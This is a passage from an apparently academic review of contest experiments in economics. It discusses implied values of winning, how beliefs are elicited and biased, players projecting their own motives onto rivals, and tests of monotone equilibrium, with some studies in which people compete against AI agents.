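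A player who raises while ahead spends 5 points, which is worthwhile only if the raise makes the rival more likely to give up. Someone who thinks a raise can scare off a person but not an optimising machine has a reason to raise only against the person. In an all-pay auction, such expectations can justify a wide range of bids, so the result is consistent with players who want only money and hold different beliefs about different rivals. Ferraz and Houf also suggest that raising may look futile against a machine that plays optimally. But a rival who might be human may equally make players want to compete, and their data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

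Playing against an agent also lowered prices, but both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1 per cent of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Two people sometimes cooperated by taking turns to win at a low price. The agents had learned from human pairs that seldom did this, and they never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising while ahead. These results cover only two agents and may not hold for others.

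The effects of the descriptions should also be treated with some caution. Everyone in a session read the same description, and the twelve sessions took place over about six weeks, so differences between sessions could contribute to the effects. The confidence intervals come close to zero. The stakes were also small, with a prize worth 20 pence per round. Anyone who finished below zero received no bonus but lost nothing, so players deep in debt could go on bidding for free. This may partly explain why 14.2 per cent of pairs paid more than the prize on average, but it does not explain why the descriptions had different effects.

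After the last round, participants guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI, and earned 15 pence if they were right. Seventy-eight per cent guessed an AI, as did 61 per cent of those who had read that their opponent was certainly human. Ferraz and Houf conclude that describing the opponent as human can raise prices even among people who do not believe the description. But participants made this guess after 30 rounds, and many may have believed the description when they began to bid.

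## Whether stated beliefs can separate error from preference

Someone who keeps raising a bid against a person but not against a machine may expect the two rivals to react differently, or may care more about beating the person. Effort alone cannot show which, because most efforts fit many combinations of belief and preference. Asking players what they expect removes the uncertainty about beliefs, provided their answers are accurate. In a lottery contest, inaccurate answers are a minor problem for measuring how much players want to win, but a much larger one for explaining why people spend more when they expect a rival to spend more.

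### The value that an effort implies

A player who expects a rival to spend y should spend x = √(Vy) − y, where V is what winning is worth to the player. Solving for V gives the value that a best responder must place on winning:

V = (x + y)²/y.

Suppose the prize is 16 tokens and a player spends 4. If the player expects the rival to spend 4 as well, the implied value is 16, and money alone explains the choice. If the player expects the rival to spend 1, the implied value is 25, so the player must want something worth another 9 tokens. The implied value is also 25 if the player expects the rival to spend 16.

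The formula can be rearranged as V = 4x + (x − y)²/y, where the belief y affects only the second term. That term is never negative, so the implied value is at least 4x whatever the player expects, which is equivalent to the ceiling of V/4 on effort. A player who spends 6 must value winning at 24 or more. The second term adds little to this minimum unless x and y are far apart. If the player who spends 6 expects the rival to spend 3, or 12, the implied value is 27.

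Errors in stated beliefs therefore hardly affect the estimated value of winning for a typical player. In the contest that Bruner and colleagues ran for a prize of 8 tokens, students spent 4.01 on average and expected their rival to spend 3.87, which implies that they valued winning at about 16, twice the prize. If they had really expected 2 or 8, the implied value would have been 18. These figures treat the average student as a single person, but they suggest that no plausible correction to the beliefs would bring the implied value down to the prize of 8.

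However, the formula counts every mistake as a preference. A student who expects the rival to spend 4 and accidentally types 8 instead of 4 seems to value winning at 36. The slip might be detectable from several choices by the same person, but not from one, because a stable taste for winning implies the same value whatever the person expects. The belief matching in Cologne fails this check, since the implied value grew with the effort that students expected.

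The formula also assumes that the player is certain of the rival's effort. A player who thinks efforts of 4 and 64 equally likely, and who wants only the prize of 100, should spend 16. An experimenter who knows only that this player expects 34 on average would calculate a value of 74. The calculated value can also be too high. A player who thinks 25 and 175 equally likely should spend about 16 on the same prize, but an average expectation of 100 would imply a value of about 134. To avoid such errors, an experimenter would have to ask how likely the player thinks each effort is.

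### Different motives, same choices

Someone who acts as if a prize of 16 tokens were worth 25 may value winning itself at 9 tokens. They may instead be spiteful, and care 56 per cent as much about each token the rival loses as about each token they gain themselves. Or they may mistakenly think the prize is worth 25. In all three cases they try to maximise 25p − x, where p is their chance of winning and x is their effort, apart from terms that their effort cannot change. They therefore choose the same effort against any given rival, so the experimenter has to change the contest to tell the three explanations apart, even with perfect knowledge of what they believe about the rival's effort.

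The table shows each player's effort when two identical players compete for a prize of 100 and each acts as if it were worth 150. It assumes that each player correctly predicts the other's effort. The last column also assumes that players overvalue any prize by half.

| Change to the contest | Joy of winning worth 50 | Spite of 0.5 | Prize overvalued by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
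| Prize doubled to 200 | 62.5 | 75 | 75 |
| Prize set to zero | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival replaced by a computer that spends 37.5 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| Players learn what the prize is really worth | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

Setting the prize to zero and replacing the rival with a computer together separate all three motives, which no single change does. The motives are harder to tell apart if tastes depend on the situation. If people enjoy winning a large prize more than a small one, joy of winning looks like an overvalued prize in the second and third rows. Joy of winning may also fade against a computer, and would then look like spite. Imprecise choice is a further complication because it also produces some spending when the prize is zero.

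Correcting the player's information matters most outside the laboratory, where firms may misjudge what a licence or a patent will earn.

Each of these changes may also alter what players expect of the rival. People who spend less against a computer may do so because they feel no spite towards it, or because they expect it to spend a different amount than a human would. An experimenter can settle this by announcing how much the computer will spend, but with a human rival the experimenter has to ask players what they expect.

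### What payment for accuracy rewards

Experimenters usually pay for accurate predictions, and the payment rule affects which number a player should report. The most common rule is quadratic scoring, under which the payment falls with the square of the error. A player who cares only about average earnings then does best to report the average effort they expect from the rival.

Rockenbach and Waligora used a version of this rule with a floor of zero. Their bonus of 4 tokens fell to 3.6 for an error of one token, 2.4 for two, 0.4 for three, and zero for larger errors. The floor protects participants from losses, but it changes the best report for someone who is unsure. A student who thinks that 4 and 16 are equally likely earns nothing by reporting the average of 10, but earns 2 tokens on average by reporting 4. In the contest of Bruner and colleagues, which paid only for exact guesses, the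 best report was the effort the participant thought most likely. The figures from the two experiments may therefore measure slightly different things.

Paying for both the contest and the prediction also lets people hedge. A contestant is most likely to lose when the rival spends heavily, so someone who dislikes risk can predict a higher effort than they expect, to earn the bonus when the contest goes badly. The Cologne students received both payments in every round, so they could have hedged. But the bonus was worth at most 9 cents, and students with the calculator predicted only about 0.4 tokens more, on average, than their rivals spent. Unless their true expectations were far too low, hedging cannot have raised their reports by much.

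### When people know the truth and report something else

People may also not report, or even hold, the beliefs an experimenter tries to give them. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, studied an auction in which the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays. The 379 participants, in Jena, each bid against a machine that, according to the instructions, was equally likely to bid any whole number in a range, such as 1 to 100. After bidding, participants divided 100 percentage points among five equal parts of that range, according to how likely they thought the machine's bid was to fall in each. Accurate answers earned up to €4.

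The correct answer was 20 points for each of the five parts of the range, but 72.6 per cent of participants gave something else, and 54.4 per cent reported a distribution that peaked away from the two ends. The average weights, from the lowest part to the highest, were 14, 23, 28, 21 and 14.

Crosetto and colleagues checked several explanations:

- Participants could not begin until they had correctly answered questions about the machine, including the chance that it would bid between 1 and 10. Among those who got that question right at the first attempt, 52 per cent still reported a peak away from the ends, compared with 61 per cent of the rest.
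- Risk aversion makes people report flatter beliefs under a quadratic rule, so it cannot create a peak.
- A risk-averse bidder who hedged would put extra weight on every bid above their own, in equal amounts. Only 9 of the 379 reports had that pattern.

Many of these reports seem to reflect participants' actual beliefs. Participants also stated their own chance of winning, and in 60 per cent of the uneven reports that figure was consistent with the weights. People who put more weight on high bids also bid more. But participants reported their beliefs after bidding, and Crosetto and colleagues acknowledge that some may have reported beliefs that justified their bids.

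How much such a bias matters depends on the contest. Suppose the prize is 100 and a rival is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. In an all-pay auction, every effort in that range earns zero on average. But a player who held the average belief reported in Jena would expect to win 86 per cent of the time by spending 80, for an average gain of 6. A slight bias towards the middle thus gives the player a reason to spend heavily. In a lottery contest, the same bias raises the best response only from about 18.9 to 19.5.

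### Projecting one's own motives onto rivals

People who badly want to win may assume that others do too, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a player knows that either a quarter or three quarters of the participants in a session are keen to win, and thinks both equally likely. If the player is keen, that is evidence for the higher share, and they should put the chance that their rival is keen at 62.5 per cent. An indifferent player should put it at 37.5 per cent.

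When players reasonably project their own preferences onto a rival, their behaviour can look like belief matching. Suppose that everyone does this in a two-player contest where winning is worth 200 to keen players and 100 to the others. In equilibrium, keen players spend 47.9 and expect their rival to spend 38.9 on average, while the others spend 24.0 and expect 32.9. A plot of effort against stated belief would seem to show the influence of beliefs, with effort rising by 24 as expected effort rises by 6. Almost all of this difference in effort comes from how much players value winning, because a rise of 6 in expected effort would change either kind of player's own effort by only about one point.

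An experiment with 422 students in Munich looked for such projection. Pairs competed for 450 points in a lottery contest, but the prize was awarded only one time in three. Otherwise the players met new rivals and competed again, up to five times. Before each contest, they predicted what their rival would spend. Students who spent more than average in the early games also expected their rivals to spend more, by about 26 points. This link weakened quickly as students met more rivals, as the theory predicts, but it never disappeared. It was similar whether or not the experimenters paid for accurate predictions. When they did, they paid for the contest and the predictions in different rounds, which ruled out hedging.

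The experiment classed students as more or less keen by the effort they chose and had no separate measure of keenness. It therefore cannot show whether keen students projected their own motives onto their rivals or whether students who expected heavy spending from them tried to keep up.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues found clearer evidence of projection outside contests. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2011), they studied a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other then responds. People who cooperate as first movers also tend to cooperate as second movers, and this link arises mainly through beliefs. What people do as second movers shapes what they expect others to do, and they act on that expectation as first movers. Comparing only people with the same beliefs would therefore miss part of the effect of preferences.

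Projection explains why people who spend more also expect more spending from a rival. It does not so easily explain why the same person spends more in rounds when they expect the rival to spend more, as the Cologne students did, because a person's taste for winning should not change from one round to the next.

### Fitting the belief to the effort

A player may also choose an effort first and then report a belief that makes it look sensible. Bauer and Wolff, in *Biases in Beliefs*, found that people do this when asked about their own opponent. When asked about everybody else, or about some unspecified person, they tend instead to assume that others resemble themselves.

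In the published version of this work, Folli and Wolff (2022) find that people adjust their reported beliefs to justify their own choices specifically when they are asked about their opponent and matching that opponent's action would pay badly. In such cases, Folli and Wolff advise asking about unrelated participants or the whole group instead. They find no sign of wishful thinking, in which people expect whatever would suit them best.

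In a lottery contest, no belief about the rival's effort justifies spending more than a quarter of the prize for money alone. By the implied-value formula, a player who spends more needs the smallest extra motive to win if they expect the rival to spend the same amount, because (x − y)²/y is then zero. A Cologne student who spent 10 tokens competing for a prize of 20 would have to value winning at 40 if they expected the rival to spend 10, and at 45 if they expected 5 or 20. We would therefore expect people who exerted too much effort and wanted to explain it as competitiveness to report that they expected their rival to spend the same amount.

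Contestants may not report beliefs that justify their own choices. In the games where Folli and Wolff found self-justification, copying the opponent was a bad idea, so a belief that justified a player's action had to differ from that action. If contestants justified their choices in the same way, those who spent a lot would report that they expected their rival to spend little, and stated beliefs would match players' own spending less closely than they do.

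Rockenbach and Waligora answer this worry by pointing out that matching also appeared in the two earlier experiments described above, in which nobody asked about beliefs. The comparison assumes that players in the earlier experiments expected their rivals to repeat their last effort, as most Cologne students roughly did.

This is good evidence that asking for beliefs did not create the pattern. It does not fully rule out reverse causation, because the same two people met in every round. If a player habitually spends 400 and the rival starts to copy this, the player's next effort will match the rival's last one, even though the player ignores the rival.

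A stronger reply is that participants in Maastricht also tended to match a computer's announced effort, up to a point, and the computer could not have been imitating them.

### Shifting beliefs at random

An experimenter could avoid both projection and self-justification by randomly varying what players expect. Half the participants, chosen by a random draw, could see the average effort from an earlier session in which people spent heavily, and the other half could see the average from a session in which people spent little. Both averages would be real. The two groups should be equally keen to win, so any difference in effort must come from the information.

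The explanations predict different responses to a change in beliefs. If Cologne students were led to expect a rival to spend 10 tokens instead of 5, those who best respond would change their own effort by only about a token, whether or not they also enjoy winning, while those who match the rival's expected effort would double theirs.

The experimenter would still need to ask some participants what they expected, to check that the information had changed their beliefs. Comparing their effort with that of participants who were not asked would show whether the question itself affects effort. Even with these checks, news that others spent heavily may also suggest that heavy spending is normal or expected, and so change what people want as well as what they believe.

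No contest experiment seems to have done this with human rivals while also measuring beliefs. The closest experiments announced a computer's effort, which fixes the belief completely but removes the human opponent. Ferraz and Houf varied the description of the opponent but did not ask players how they expected that opponent to respond.

### Testing whether any equilibrium fits

Even without stated beliefs, a researcher can test whether any set of private motives could make the observed efforts an equilibrium. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*. In their framework, each player privately knows what winning is worth to them, and equilibrium strategies are monotone, meaning that players who value winning more exert more effort.

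In a lottery contest where each unit of effort costs 1, the test calculates the value that would make an effort x a best response to what rivals actually do:

V = x / average of p(1 − p),

where p is the chance of winning with effort x, and the average runs over the rivals' observed efforts. With only one possible rival effort, this is the implied-value formula again. The test therefore replaces stated beliefs with the assumption that players know how their rivals behave. If the implied value rises with effort, some distribution of private values makes the data an equilibrium. If it falls anywhere, none does.

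However, Hsu and colleagues show that in a lottery contest the implied value always rises with effort, as long as each unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. The test can then never reject equilibrium. Suppose that two people compete for 100, and that a third of players spend 10, a third spend 30 and a third spend 60. These efforts are an equilibrium if the three groups value winning at 54, 136 and 303. A researcher who allows any private values can describe any spread of efforts as sensible responses to correct beliefs. Only other facts, such as the experimenter's statement that the prize is 100, make that description doubtful.

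The test can reject equilibrium if the marginal cost of effort falls as effort rises. Hsu and colleagues construct an example of this in which two players choose efforts between 1 and 2. If players are equally likely to choose any effort in that range, the implied value rises from 2.30 at the bottom to 2.494, then falls to 2.489 at the top. A monotone equilibrium cannot produce this fall, but a researcher would need an enormous sample to detect it.

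All-pay auctions look more promising. With two players, by the same reasoning, the value implied by an effort is 1 divided by the density of the rivals' efforts at that point. If efforts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the density is 1/100 and the implied value is 100 everywhere. If twice as many players choose efforts around 90 as around 50, a player who spends 90 has half the implied value of one who spends 50, which no monotone equilibrium allows. With more than two players, efforts in experiments bunch at both the high and low ends, so those data may well fail the test.

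So far, Hsu and colleagues have applied the test only to bids for road-paving contracts. They found some evidence against monotone equilibrium in Sweden during a period when a cartel was operating. They found none in California, where the market was thought to be competitive, and none in Finland, although courts had established that a cartel operated there too. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that bidders are playing an equilibrium.

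A rejection would show that at least one assumption is wrong. Players' values might be related to one another, or some players might come from a population with different values. If neither is true, the players are not in equilibrium, and Hsu and colleagues list mistakes, collusion and best responses to biased beliefs as possible reasons. To tell biased beliefs from mistakes, a researcher would still need to know what the players expected.
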